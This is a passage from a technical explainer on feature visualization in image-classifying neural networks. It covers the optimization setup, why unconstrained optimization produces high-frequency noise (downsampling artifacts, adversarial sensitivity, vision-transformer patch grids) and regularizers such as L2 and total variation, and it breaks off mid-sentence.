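# Regularization and Image Parameterization in Feature Visualization by Optimization

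## Setting up the optimization

Feature visualization is a way to study neural networks that process images. A researcher chooses part of a trained network, such as a single artificial neuron or the output for the class "bell pepper", and runs an optimization to build an image to which that part responds as strongly as possible. The image then serves as evidence of what the part detects. The technique belongs to interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks work in terms people can understand. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) opens its survey with a precedent from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges of a certain orientation. They had to try one image after another, whereas a researcher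 studying an artificial network can calculate how to change the image to increase the response.

The older name for the procedure is activation maximization. The target is the part of the network under study, and the objective is the number that the optimization increases, usually the target's activation. Optimizing the objective alone tends to produce high-frequency noise, which is rapid pixel-to-pixel variation that activates the network but is meaningless to a person. Much of the literature concerns ways to avoid this noise.

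### The network and its gradient

A network receives an image as an array of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks, which pass the array through a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input and computes how well each filter matches the local patch at every position. The map of responses from one filter is a channel, and a single position in that map is a neuron. Between convolutions, the rectifier (ReLU) sets negative values to zero, and max pooling shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine the responses into one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

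In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used a network with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, followed by a layer of 4,096 units and a final layer of 1,000 logits. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Channels further from the input respond to more complicated patterns. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that in GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network used to make many of the pictures in this literature, channels progress from edges to textures, patterns, parts of objects and then whole objects.

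Each of these operations has a derivative almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives the derivative of any activation with respect to any pixel. Backpropagation computes it layer by layer, from the target back to the image. Simonyan and colleagues write out the rules. Going back through a convolution means convolving the incoming gradient with the flipped filter. A rectifier passes the gradient on where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the maximum. The result is an array of the same shape as the image, and each entry gives how fast the activation would rise with that colour value. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, whereas feature visualization freezes the weights and adjusts the image.

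### The basic loop

If x is the image and L(x) the objective, the task is to find

x* = argmaxₓ L(x).

For a deep network no formula gives the answer, so one climbs towards it in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∂L(xₜ)/∂xₜ,

where η is the step size. Each pass runs the image forward through the network to obtain L, runs the gradient back to the pixels, and adds a small multiple of it to the image. The loop usually starts from random noise and stops when L no longer rises or after a set number of steps. Since L has many peaks, the loop can only promise a local maximum.

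Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and named it activation maximization. After every step, they rescaled the image to a fixed norm, ‖x‖ = ρ, where ρ is the average norm of the images in the dataset. Without this constraint, making the pixels larger could increase the activation of a first-layer unit without limit, because the unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels. With the norm fixed, the best image for that unit is its filter, up to scale. They tried the method on two early kinds of deep network, using 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 natural-image patches. To their surprise, most runs from nine random starts arrived at roughly the same pattern. On 20 × 20 patches the runs no longer agreed, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

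Simonyan and colleagues carried the idea over to a large ImageNet classifier. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty,

argmax_I S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where I is the image, S_c the logit of class c, and λ the weight of the penalty. They started from the zero image, and since they had trained the network on data centred at zero, they added the average training image to the result at the end. A supervised classifier also saves some labour, because the researcher knows in advance which output stands for which class. Earlier work on an unsupervised network had needed a separate set of annotated images to find that out.

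Erhan and colleagues ran the optimization nine times per unit and kept the run with the highest activation. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which applied the loop to a model that predicts brain responses, instead recommends inspecting several runs and choosing among them by eye. For a cortical region known to respond to faces, the run with the cleanest face was not the run with the highest activation. This is evidence from one region in one model, and choosing by eye lets the researcher's expectations influence the choice. But the mismatch is unsurprising, because L measures excitation and has no term for legibility.

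### Choosing the objective

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list five common objectives for a convolutional classifier.

| Objective | Quantity to raise | What the image is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one channel's activation at one position | the pattern that excites the filter at that place |
| Channel | one channel's activation over all positions | the filter's pattern, wherever it fits |
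| Layer (DeepDream) | the squared activations of a whole layer | whatever the layer responds to |
| Class logit | one class score before the softmax | evidence for the class |
| Class probability | one class score after the softmax | evidence for the class relative to all others |

They used the channel objective for most of their own pictures. The layer objective behaves differently from the others because it squares each activation a. The derivative of a² is 2a times the derivative of a, so the ascent most strongly amplifies whatever already activates the layer, and a faint resemblance in the starting image grows into a strong one. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches or "tokens", have no convolutional channels in their main layers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) instead uses one hidden dimension of a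 layer, aggregated over all tokens, as the counterpart of a channel.

For classes, the choice between logit and probability matters more than it might seem. The softmax probability of class c is

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ),

and it can rise because S_c rises or because the other scores fall. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 0 and 0. The first has a probability of about 0.79. Push the other two down to −3 and the probability climbs to about 0.99, although the evidence for the first class has not changed at all. The gradient contains the same two routes:

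∇ log P_c = ∇S_c − Σⱼ Pⱼ ∇Sⱼ.

The first term adds evidence for the class, and the second removes evidence for every class in proportion to its current probability. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits for this reason, and when they tried the probability the results were "not visually prominent". Olah and colleagues also obtained better pictures from logits, but they doubt that the usual explanation fully accounts for the difference. The softmax may also be hard to optimize through. They tried a reformulation with the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is generally more tractable, but saw no improvement over raw probabilities. This is some evidence against the optimization explanation, but it doesn't establish the usual one.

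However, an image that maximizes the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" output as well, possibly even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend the softmax, or its logarithm, for finding what is specific to a unit. Olah and colleagues add that probabilities stop being a problem under very strong regularization by a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. Logits are therefore the sensible default for lightly constrained optimization, though probabilities become attractive once something else keeps the image realistic.

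The optimization can target any direction in activation space, meaning any weighted combination of activations, because these combinations have gradients just as single neurons and channels do. Olah and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that single units are not always the natural targets, although they found random directions interpretable less often. Current work often takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimizes both a raw channel and an autoencoder feature from the same layer, so that a difference in legibility can be attributed to the autoencoder.

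### Spatial frequency and natural images

Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Spatial frequency counts how many cycles of a wave fit into a given distance, such as the width of the picture. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark; the highest frequency that a grid of pixels can hold alternates from one pixel to the next, which in an image 256 pixels wide makes 128 cycles. The Fourier transform finds the waves. For an image x of M by N pixels it is

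F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · exp(−2πi(um/M + vn/N)),

and each F(u, v) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave with frequency (u, v), its phase gives the wave's position, and the squared magnitude is the power. The transform loses nothing. A row of 18 pixels, in an example by Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, becomes the amplitudes of nine sines and nine cosines, and the inverse transform turns them back into pixels. Fourier coefficients are simply another set of coordinates for the same image, and an optimizer can work in them as well as in pixels.

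In photographs, these coordinates are much larger at low frequencies than at high ones. Field analysed six scenes from England and Greece without buildings or roads, and found that magnitude falls roughly as 1/f with frequency f, so power falls as 1/f². A wave of 100 cycles per picture would then have about a ten-thousandth of the power of a wave of one cycle. Six photographs are a small sample, but later measurements support the finding. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, review many studies in which power falls as 1/fᵖ, with p typically near 2. Field notes that there are exceptions, such as a field of grass or the night sky.

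One consequence is that every octave, or doubling of frequency, carries about the same energy. In the two-dimensional frequency plane a ring at frequency f has circumference 2πf, so the energy between f and 2f is

∫ (k/f²) · 2πf df = 2πk · ln 2,

whatever the value of f. This is the spectrum to expect if the statistics of scenes do not depend on viewing distance. White noise, by contrast, has a flat spectrum, and an image in which the fine waves are as strong as the coarse ones looks like no ordinary photograph.

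Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values. If that similarity depends only on the distance and direction between two pixels, not on their position in the picture, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated, as Simoncelli and Olshausen explain. Dividing each coefficient by its typical size then gives them all equal variance. This step is called whitening.

Most of an image's recognizable structure lies in its phase, so random noise with a 1/f magnitude spectrum has no edges or contours. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) observed that an image rebuilt from phases alone often looks like a sharpened, noisy version of the original, while one rebuilt from magnitudes alone bears no resemblance to it. *Amplitude swapping*, a software demonstration, exchanges the phases of two photographs. Each result generally looks like the photograph that supplied its phases, but according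 to the demonstration's notes, the magnitudes can determine what one sees in textures with power concentrated at a few frequencies. A later method, MACO, relies on the importance of phase by holding the magnitudes constant and optimizing only the phases, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes.

### Three places to intervene

One can steer the result at three points in the loop, most directly through the objective. Regularization changes which image counts as best by subtracting a penalty R(x) for undesirable images and maximizing L(x) − λR(x). A regularizer can also be an operation, such as slightly blurring the whole image at every step, which doesn't require writing down or differentiating R. Randomly transforming the image before each step also changes the objective, since it replaces the response to one image with an average response over many shifted or rotated copies.

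Preconditioning leaves the objective unchanged and instead multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before adding it to the image. This makes the ascent faster in some directions and slower in others. Blurring the gradient, for example, slows the growth of high frequencies, but fine detail can still build up where the gradient keeps adding it. Blurring the image itself gradually removes fine detail that has already accumulated. Olah and colleagues equate blurring the image with a frequency-dependent penalty.

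The remaining place is the mapping from the optimized numbers to the pixels. One writes x = g(z) and optimizes z, where z might hold Fourier coefficients or the weights of a small network that paints the image. This choice is the parameterization. When g is linear, x = Az, it amounts to preconditioning. The gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇L, so a step in z moves the image by

Δx = η · AAᵀ∇L,

which is a pixel step with P = AAᵀ. If A is invertible, every image remains within reach and all the maxima stay where they were; only the speed in each direction changes, and with it the maximum that a given start will lead to. A mapping that can produce only some images is another matter. A generator network trained on photographs rules out most conceivable images before the optimization begins, and so it constrains the answer as a strong regularizer would.

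In practice, researchers combine these interventions. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimizes a 128 × 128 image in preconditioned Fourier space and adds two penalties to the objective, one on the squared Fourier coefficients and one on absolute pixel values, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴. The pixel penalty is meant to favour dark backgrounds, which shows how the objective can include a preference about the image's appearance.

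### From free optimization to real images

Olah and colleagues order the approaches by how strongly they constrain the image, starting with optimization without any regularization. Frequency penalties, random transformations and learned priors (models trained on real images) come next. The most constrained approach is to search a dataset for the real images that most activate the target, instead of synthesizing an image.

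Unregularized optimization can exploit responses that never occur on real inputs, so its images may reveal little about how the network behaves in use. Real images contain misleading correlations. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch is responsible. A strong learned prior can cause some of the same confusion, because a realistic branch may appear in the picture because of the prior rather than the unit. Hand-made regularizers may also introduce external biases, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

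The main argument for optimizing an image instead of examining real examples is causal. An optimized image contains what drives the target up, and there is no reason for it to contain features that merely accompany the cause in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues add that a dataset may lack the informative images, that testing every neuron on a large collection takes a lot of computation, and that the usual nine top images may show only one of several things a unit responds to. With a strong enough prior, optimization also works without the training set, which is sometimes unavailable. Researchers can use optimization to find how a given picture would have to change for another neuron to respond, which is hard to do with a fixed collection of photographs.

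Dataset examples still have the clear advantage of variety. They can show weak and moderate responses as well as extreme ones, whereas an optimization typically produces a single extreme image. Experiments with human subjects are needed to determine which kind of picture helps people more. The two also work well together. The optimized image for one GoogLeNet unit had eyes and downward-curving edges, suggesting that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues optimized for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture instead. Most of the real images that activated the unit fitted that reading, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

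## Why unconstrained optimization produces noise

Without constraints, the basic optimization loop maximizes its target but produces a useless picture. Nguyen and colleagues ran it from a random image to maximize the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet. The output responded strongly and CaffeNet classified the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency patterns in it. Olah and colleagues report in *Feature Visualization* that they got noise even after carefully tuning the step size. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects tends to appear too, but the noise still dominates.

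A noisy image can look like the product of a broken optimizer, so it helps to check the activation first. If the activation has barely changed, the problem is probably the step size or the code. If the optimizer is working, the activation can rise far above the values that real images produce, even though the result is noise. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* reports that one raw channel in the image generator Stable Diffusion peaked at 11.7, against 2.5 to 3.5 in normal operation. At two of the three stages of image generation tested, the results were noise that varied with the random seed. But high activation alone doesn't identify the problem, because a sparse-autoencoder feature in the same layer reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and its image showed readable diagonal strokes.

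The spectrum is a better guide. It plots the magnitude of the image's Fourier transform at each frequency, averaged over all directions. In a photograph the curve falls roughly as 1/f, whereas in a noisy visualization it stays high at high frequencies. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) reduces this curve to the slope of its best-fitting line. A steep negative slope means little high-frequency content, and a slope near zero means a lot. The paper applies this measure to gradients and to maps of which pixels matter, but it works for any image. A run that starts from white noise has a flat spectrum before the first step, so one should also check the difference between the final image and the starting one. Otherwise, leftover noise could be mistaken for noise that the optimization added.

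### Uneven gradients from downsampling

Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps as the signal moves through the layers. One way to do this is a strided convolution, in which the filter moves several pixels at a time. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, found that the reverse operation, which networks that generate images use to enlarge their feature maps, easily leaves a checkerboard pattern. Backpropagation through a strided convolution uses the same operation, so the pattern can also appear in the gradient.

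A single row of pixels is enough to see why. Take pixels x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and a filter with three weights that moves two pixels at a time. Its outputs are

yᵢ = w₀x₂ᵢ + w₁x₂ᵢ₊₁ + w₂x₂ᵢ₊₂.

Output y₀ uses pixels 0, 1 and 2, and y₁ uses pixels 2, 3 and 4. Pixel 2 feeds both outputs, while pixels 1 and 3 feed only one each. Away from the edges, every even-numbered pixel feeds two outputs and every odd-numbered pixel feeds one. If gᵢ is the gradient that reaches yᵢ from the later layers, the chain rule gives

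∂L/∂x₂ᵢ = w₀gᵢ + w₂gᵢ₋₁ for even pixels,

∂L/∂x₂ᵢ₊₁ = w₁gᵢ for odd pixels.

If all the weights and all the gᵢ are 1, the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1. This is a constant 1.5 plus a wave of amplitude 0.5 that changes sign at every pixel, which is the highest frequency the row can represent. Since the incoming gradient was uniform, the alternation comes entirely from the stride.

In two dimensions, the patterns along the two axes multiply. With a 3 × 3 filter of ones, one row of the gradient runs 4, 2, 4, 2 and the next runs 2, 1, 2, 1, so some pixels receive four times the gradient of others.

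Suitable weights can cancel the effect. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient is even whenever w₁ = w₀ + w₂, as with the weights 1, 2, 1. Odena and colleagues note that image generators could in principle learn such weights, but that doing so restricts the possible filters and is difficult in practice. Ordinary classifier training doesn't reward an even gradient.

A filter whose width is a multiple of the stride gives every pixel the same number of outputs, but the gradient can still be uneven. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with stride 2, where three weights are 1 and the fourth is −1. Because the stride is 2, each pixel contributes to only one output, through only one of the four weights. When the objective is the sum of the outputs, a quarter of the pixels therefore receive a gradient of −1 and the rest receive +1,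 in a regular grid.

Stacking strided layers makes the pattern more complicated. If the row above passes through two layers of the same kind, with all weights equal to 1, the gradient at the pixels repeats 3, 2, 3, 1. After three layers it repeats 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1. The largest value is then five times the smallest, or 25 times in two dimensions, and the pattern contains waves with periods of 2, 4 and 8 pixels. Real filters have mixed signs, so their gradients won't match these numbers exactly. Odena and colleagues found that stacked layers can cancel each other's patterns but often compound them, while layers with a stride of 1 dampen them.

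Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because only the largest value in each window receives any. Average pooling would give each value in a 2 × 2 window a quarter of the gradient. The position of the largest value depends on the image, so max pooling doesn't produce a regular grid. Odena and colleagues believe it causes the less organized high-frequency patterns that they saw next to the checkerboards.

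These patterns appear in optimized images. When Odena and colleagues ran DeepDream with the network at a fixed position, the image had severe artifacts because the same pixels received larger gradients at every step. Moving the network to a different position at each step reduced the artifacts. They saw a similar effect in generative adversarial networks, where a generator learns to make images by following the gradient of a discriminator, a second network that is trained to distinguish the generated images from real ones. With a generator that had no bias for or against checkerboards, a stride of 2 in the discriminator's first layer led to strong artifacts that repeated every two pixels, while a stride of 1 led to only very mild ones.

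### Is the architecture really responsible?

Muzellec and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network and measuring the gradient's spectrum at every layer. In a trained ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, the high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks and stayed roughly stable within blocks. A ResNet50 with random weights showed nearly the same profile, so training cannot be the cause of the jumps. Replacing the max pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling reduced the high frequencies considerably, though some remained.

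They repeated the measurements on VGG16, a simpler network, with similar results. Reducing the stride of its max pooling to 1 also reduced the high frequencies, but raising it from 2 to 4 made no significant difference. This is strong evidence that downsampling puts high frequencies into the gradient. But it doesn't show how much of the noise in a finished visualization comes from downsampling, because they measured gradients at given images, and an optimization takes hundreds of steps.

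Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that features irrelevant to the target can also add noise to the gradient by passing through the rectifiers. They got cleaner maps by setting a threshold at each layer during backpropagation. But Muzellec and colleagues found that in VGG16, the layers between the pooling steps smooth the gradient. So although rectifiers may well scatter gradient over irrelevant parts of an image, they don't seem to be the main source of the high frequencies.

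One might conclude that the checkerboard is a numerical error that should simply be removed. But the gradient is exact. If one pixel has four times the gradient of its neighbour, then a small change to that pixel really does move the activation four times as much. A step of size η along the gradient g raises the objective by approximately

η‖g‖²,

and this total divides among the frequencies in proportion to the gradient's power at each. If high frequencies hold half of the power, they supply half of the immediate gain.

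Muzellec and colleagues found that they could filter high frequencies out of the gradient and still predict the network's response to a small perturbation almost as well, and they concluded that these frequencies are uninformative. That may be fair when the aim is to explain a decision about a photograph. Gradient ascent differs because each step follows the full gradient, including its high frequencies.

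Herdt and colleagues provide further evidence that the uneven gradient reflects the network's real behaviour. In several trained classifiers, they replaced all but the first strided convolution with a smoother form of downsampling, trained to reproduce the original layers' outputs. The gradients became smoother, and ResNet50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, so the checkerboard seems to matter little for classifying photographs accurately. But when they deleted the pixels marked as most important, the modified ImageNet networks kept their predictions longer than the originals, with deletion scores 11.8% higher on average. They suggest that the original networks relied on fewer pixels because strided convolution makes some pixels count more than others.

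### Sensitivity to patterns that people do not see

Uneven gradients explain why some pixels matter more than others. But to explain why a network would classify an image of static as a bell pepper with very high confidence, we have to look at what networks respond to.

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a photograph can make a network misclassify it. In one well-known case, a network labelled a photograph an ostrich although it still looked like a school bus. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the kind of gradient ascent used for feature visualization can produce these altered photographs, which are called adversarial examples. The main differences are that an adversarial attack starts from a photograph and usually limits the size of the change.

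Fooling images are like adversarial examples, but are made without a starting photograph. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks assigned to familiar classes with very high confidence. They made some with gradient ascent and others with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images and keeps those with the highest class scores. The evolutionary algorithm never calculates a gradient, so fooling images are not merely a by-product of backpropagation.

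A linear example shows how invisible changes can have such large effects. Suppose that, near the current image, the activation is a weighted sum of the pixel values, L(x) = w · x. A change δ raises it by

w · δ = Σₖ wₖδₖ.

If no value may change by more than ε, the best choice is to move each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Every term is then positive, and the gain is

ε · Σₖ |wₖ|.

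A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let each weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be the size of one of the 255 steps between black and white, a change too small to notice. Changing one value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the activation by about 0.00004, but changing every value this way raises it by 5.9. If the activation is a class logit and the other logits stay the same, the odds of that class increase more than 300-fold. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out and typically move the activation by about 0.015.

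Getting the same gain of 5.9 from a visible patch of 20 × 20 pixels would require changing each of its 1,200 values by about 125 steps. Spreading the change over the whole image is therefore an easy way to raise the activation without drawing anything recognizable. Real networks are not linear, but they are approximately linear for small enough changes to the image.

The example explains why tiny changes add up, but not why they form a fine-grained pattern. The best change copies the signs of the weights, so smooth weights would give a smooth pattern. One possible reason is that photographs have very little power at high frequencies. If a network is equally sensitive to a wave of 1 cycle per picture and a wave of 100 cycles, the finer wave contributes only about a ten-thousandth as much to the variation in the activation. Training on photographs therefore puts little pressure on the network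 to remove this sensitivity. An optimizer, however, can make both waves equally strong and gain as much from one as from the other. There are also far more fine waves than coarse ones. In a 224 × 224 image, fewer than one in a hundred has a frequency below 10 cycles per picture. This argument rests only on arithmetic, though, and it assumes that the sensitivity is something training failed to remove.

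*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that networks learn much of this sensitivity because it is useful. It distinguishes robust features, which still predict the label after a small adversarial change, from non-robust features, which predict it on ordinary images but which a small change can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. The new training set looked mislabelled to a person, but a second network trained only on this set classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have carried information that also holds for real photographs.

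For feature visualization, this would mean that some of the noise shows what the target detects, but in a form people can't interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi similarly cite evidence that networks can generalize well from textures and high-frequency features that people may not recognize. But Ilyas and colleagues' experiment used small changes to photographs. Unconstrained optimization moves much further from real images, so the features it finds there may not all predict a label.

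### Testing the explanations against each other

The two explanations make different predictions, at least when each is taken as the main cause of the noise.

| Network | If downsampling is the main cause | If learned sensitivity is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | high frequencies already present in the gradient | no particular excess before training |
| Trained without strides or max pooling | much less noise | noise remains |
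| Adversarially trained, with the usual layers | noise remains | much less noise |
| Vision transformer | patterns aligned with its patches | noise unrelated to the patches |

For the gradient, the measurements by Muzellec and colleagues favour downsampling on the first two rows. Adversarial training gives the opposite result. Each training step alters the images to increase the network's error, then trains the network to classify them correctly. The network learns to rely less on patterns that a small change can reverse, while its layers stay the same.

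In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) maximized individual components of the representation in ordinary and adversarially trained networks, without any regularizer. The ordinary networks produced noise, but the adversarially trained ones produced recognizable patterns. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) obtained recognizable objects by raising the class scores of an adversarially trained classifier. They drew their starting images from a simple statistical model of each class, which supplied some of the coarse colour and layout, so the first experiment is the cleaner test. An adversarially trained ResNet still has its strided layers, so downsampling alone is not enough to make noise dominate the image.

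*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) compared an adversarially trained ResNet-20 with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images, but produced no feature visualizations. The adversarially trained network had smoother first-layer filters, with less high-frequency content. In its first-layer activations, the ratio of the average signal to everything else rose during training from 1.00 to 6.36, compared with 1.01 to 2.03 in the ordinary network. Keeping just the central 16 × 16 block of Fourier coefficients in the test images reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 76.67% to 74.18%.

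Adversarial changes against this network were also concentrated at low frequencies. This fits the linear example, in which the best change copies the weights. The frequency of adversarial patterns therefore depends on the network under attack, so they aren't always high-frequency noise.

The results on adversarially trained networks don't rule out a role for downsampling, because training can also change how strong a checkerboard the strides leave in the gradient. Smooth filters, such as one with weights 1, 2, 1, can come closer to the balance that cancels the checkerboard. Herdt and colleagues report scores compatible with this. They used integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, to find the pixels or hidden units that mattered most. Their two ordinary ImageNet networks scored best when the method was applied in hidden layers, while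 the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored best at the input pixels, with its original strided layers in place. These scores measure how well the method ranks pixels or hidden units by importance, so they are only indirect evidence of a cleaner gradient.

The two causes most plausibly work together. Training determines which patterns the network responds to, and downsampling concentrates the response on certain pixels. Odena and colleagues suggested that this concentration might make adversarial examples worse, because small changes to a few pixels would have outsized effects, but they did not investigate the idea.

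Later work found grid patterns in adversarial changes. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) added 1,000 different samples of random noise to each photograph and summed the resulting adversarial changes. A faint checkerboard emerged. Stronger noise made it clearer but also changed its period. *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense* (2020) points out that every step of an attack passes through the same layers, which might explain why different attacks on one architecture can leave similar periodic traces. Both papers offer the link to the architecture as a possible explanation, but neither isolates it experimentally. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they did not fully understand why the patterns form. The evidence for each cause has since become much stronger, but how much each contributes to a finished image is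 still unknown.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no max pooling and, in their standard form, no series of strided convolutions, so one might expect much cleaner gradients. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering out high frequencies helped less in a transformer than in convolutional networks. They attribute the difference to the lack of max pooling and striding, but also suggest that a different mechanism may be at work in transformers.

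However, a standard transformer does take one very large stride, at the input. It cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and multiplies each patch xₚ by the same matrix E to produce a token. This is equivalent to a convolution with a filter size and stride of 16. If δₚ is the gradient that reaches the token, the gradient for the pixels in its patch is

∂L/∂xₚ = Eᵀδₚ.

Two neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border get their gradients from different tokens. If neighbouring tokens have similar gradients, the same pattern repeats every 16 pixels. If they don't, the borders can show up as seams. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared maps based on input gradients from two ResNets and a transformer with 16 × 16 patches, and only the transformer's maps had this visible patch structure. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision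 Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a distinct source of aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling an image too coarsely to capture its fine detail. Because of this aliasing, a small shift of the image relative to the grid can change the output.

The patch grid can't explain all of the noise, because the amount differs between targets that share the same grid. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, visualized several parts of a transformer with 16 × 16 patches. High-frequency patterns dominated the images for the queries, keys and values, which the attention layers use to exchange information between tokens. The images for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, were far more readable.

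Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the queries, keys and values have only 768 dimensions, while the feed-forward layer expands each token to 3,072. With fewer dimensions, each one may have to represent several unrelated concepts, and no single image can show them all. They did not test this explanation by changing the width of a network. Width is also not the only difference, because they recorded the feed-forward activations after a nonlinear function, which may itself make individual dimensions easier to interpret.

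The Stable Diffusion experiments in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* offer some support for the crowding explanation, because features from a sparse autoencoder, which separates mixed concepts, gave clearer images than raw channels from the same layer. But those runs started from an image that already contained signs of the feature. Without such a starting image, every raw channel and every autoencoder feature in the tuning experiments collapsed into high-frequency noise, so separating the concepts isn't enough to remove the noise.

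## Penalizing high frequencies

The most direct remedy for the noise is to make rapid variation between neighbouring pixels costly. In the penalized objective L(x) − λR(x), the weight λ sets how much activation to give up for a cleaner image, and each step follows both gradients:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η(∇L(xₜ) − λ∇R(xₜ)).

When the regularizer is an operation r, such as a blur, Nguyen and colleagues write the step as

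xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + η∇L(xₜ).

### The L2 norm

Simonyan and colleagues' penalty, λ‖x‖², has the gradient 2λx, so each step multiplies the whole image by 1 − 2ηλ before adding the activation gradient. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* applied the penalty in this form, multiplying the image by 0.99 at every step. With this penalty, the average class probability was 98.6%, compared with more than 99.99% without regularization, and the images were more recognizable.

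The L2 norm penalizes contrast regardless of frequency. The sum of the squared pixels is proportional to the total power of the Fourier coefficients, so a fine wave receives the same penalty as a coarse wave of the same strength. The penalty stops noise from growing without limit and keeps unused parts of the image near grey, but it doesn't favour smooth images over rough ones.

A higher power limits extreme values more selectively. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values. Doubling a pixel's value then multiplies its penalty by 64, compared with 4 for squares, so the penalty is close to zero for ordinary values and very large for extreme ones.

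### Total variation

To penalize roughness itself, Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, which measures differences between neighbouring pixels. Their task was feature inversion, which means finding an image that produces the same activations in a chosen layer as a given photograph. The penalty works the same way in feature visualization:

R(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ [(x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))² + (x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))²]^(β/2).

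The penalty for a colour image is the sum of the penalties for its three channels. Setting β = 1 gives total variation proper, and β = 2 gives the sum of squared differences. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) point out that the β = 2 version, which they had earlier called a total variation norm, is a quadratic norm.

The exponent strongly affects the penalty on edges. The table shows this for a single row of 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Its last column gives the L2 penalty, measured from mid-grey, for comparison.

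| Row | Absolute differences (β = 1) | Squared differences (β = 2) | L2 norm, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating 0, 1, 0, 1 | 223 | 223 | 56 |
| One edge from 0 to 1 in the middle | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Smooth ramp from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.0045 | 18.8 |
| Faint alternation, 0.45 and 0.55 | 22.3 | 2.23 | 0.56 |
| Stripes four pixels wide | 55 | 55 | 56 |

The ramp consists of 223 steps of 1/223 each. Their absolute values add up to 1, but their squares add up to only 1/223. With β = 1, the edge and the ramp therefore receive the same penalty, so softening the edge gains nothing. With β = 2, the edge's penalty is 223 times the ramp's, and the optimization can remove almost all of it by smearing the edge across the row. Squared differences also penalize faint noise less, about as much as two edges, compared with 22 edges under absolute differences. The L2 norm penalizes the alternating noise and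 the edge equally.

The derivative explains how absolute differences remove noise without softening the edge. For pixel xᵢ it is

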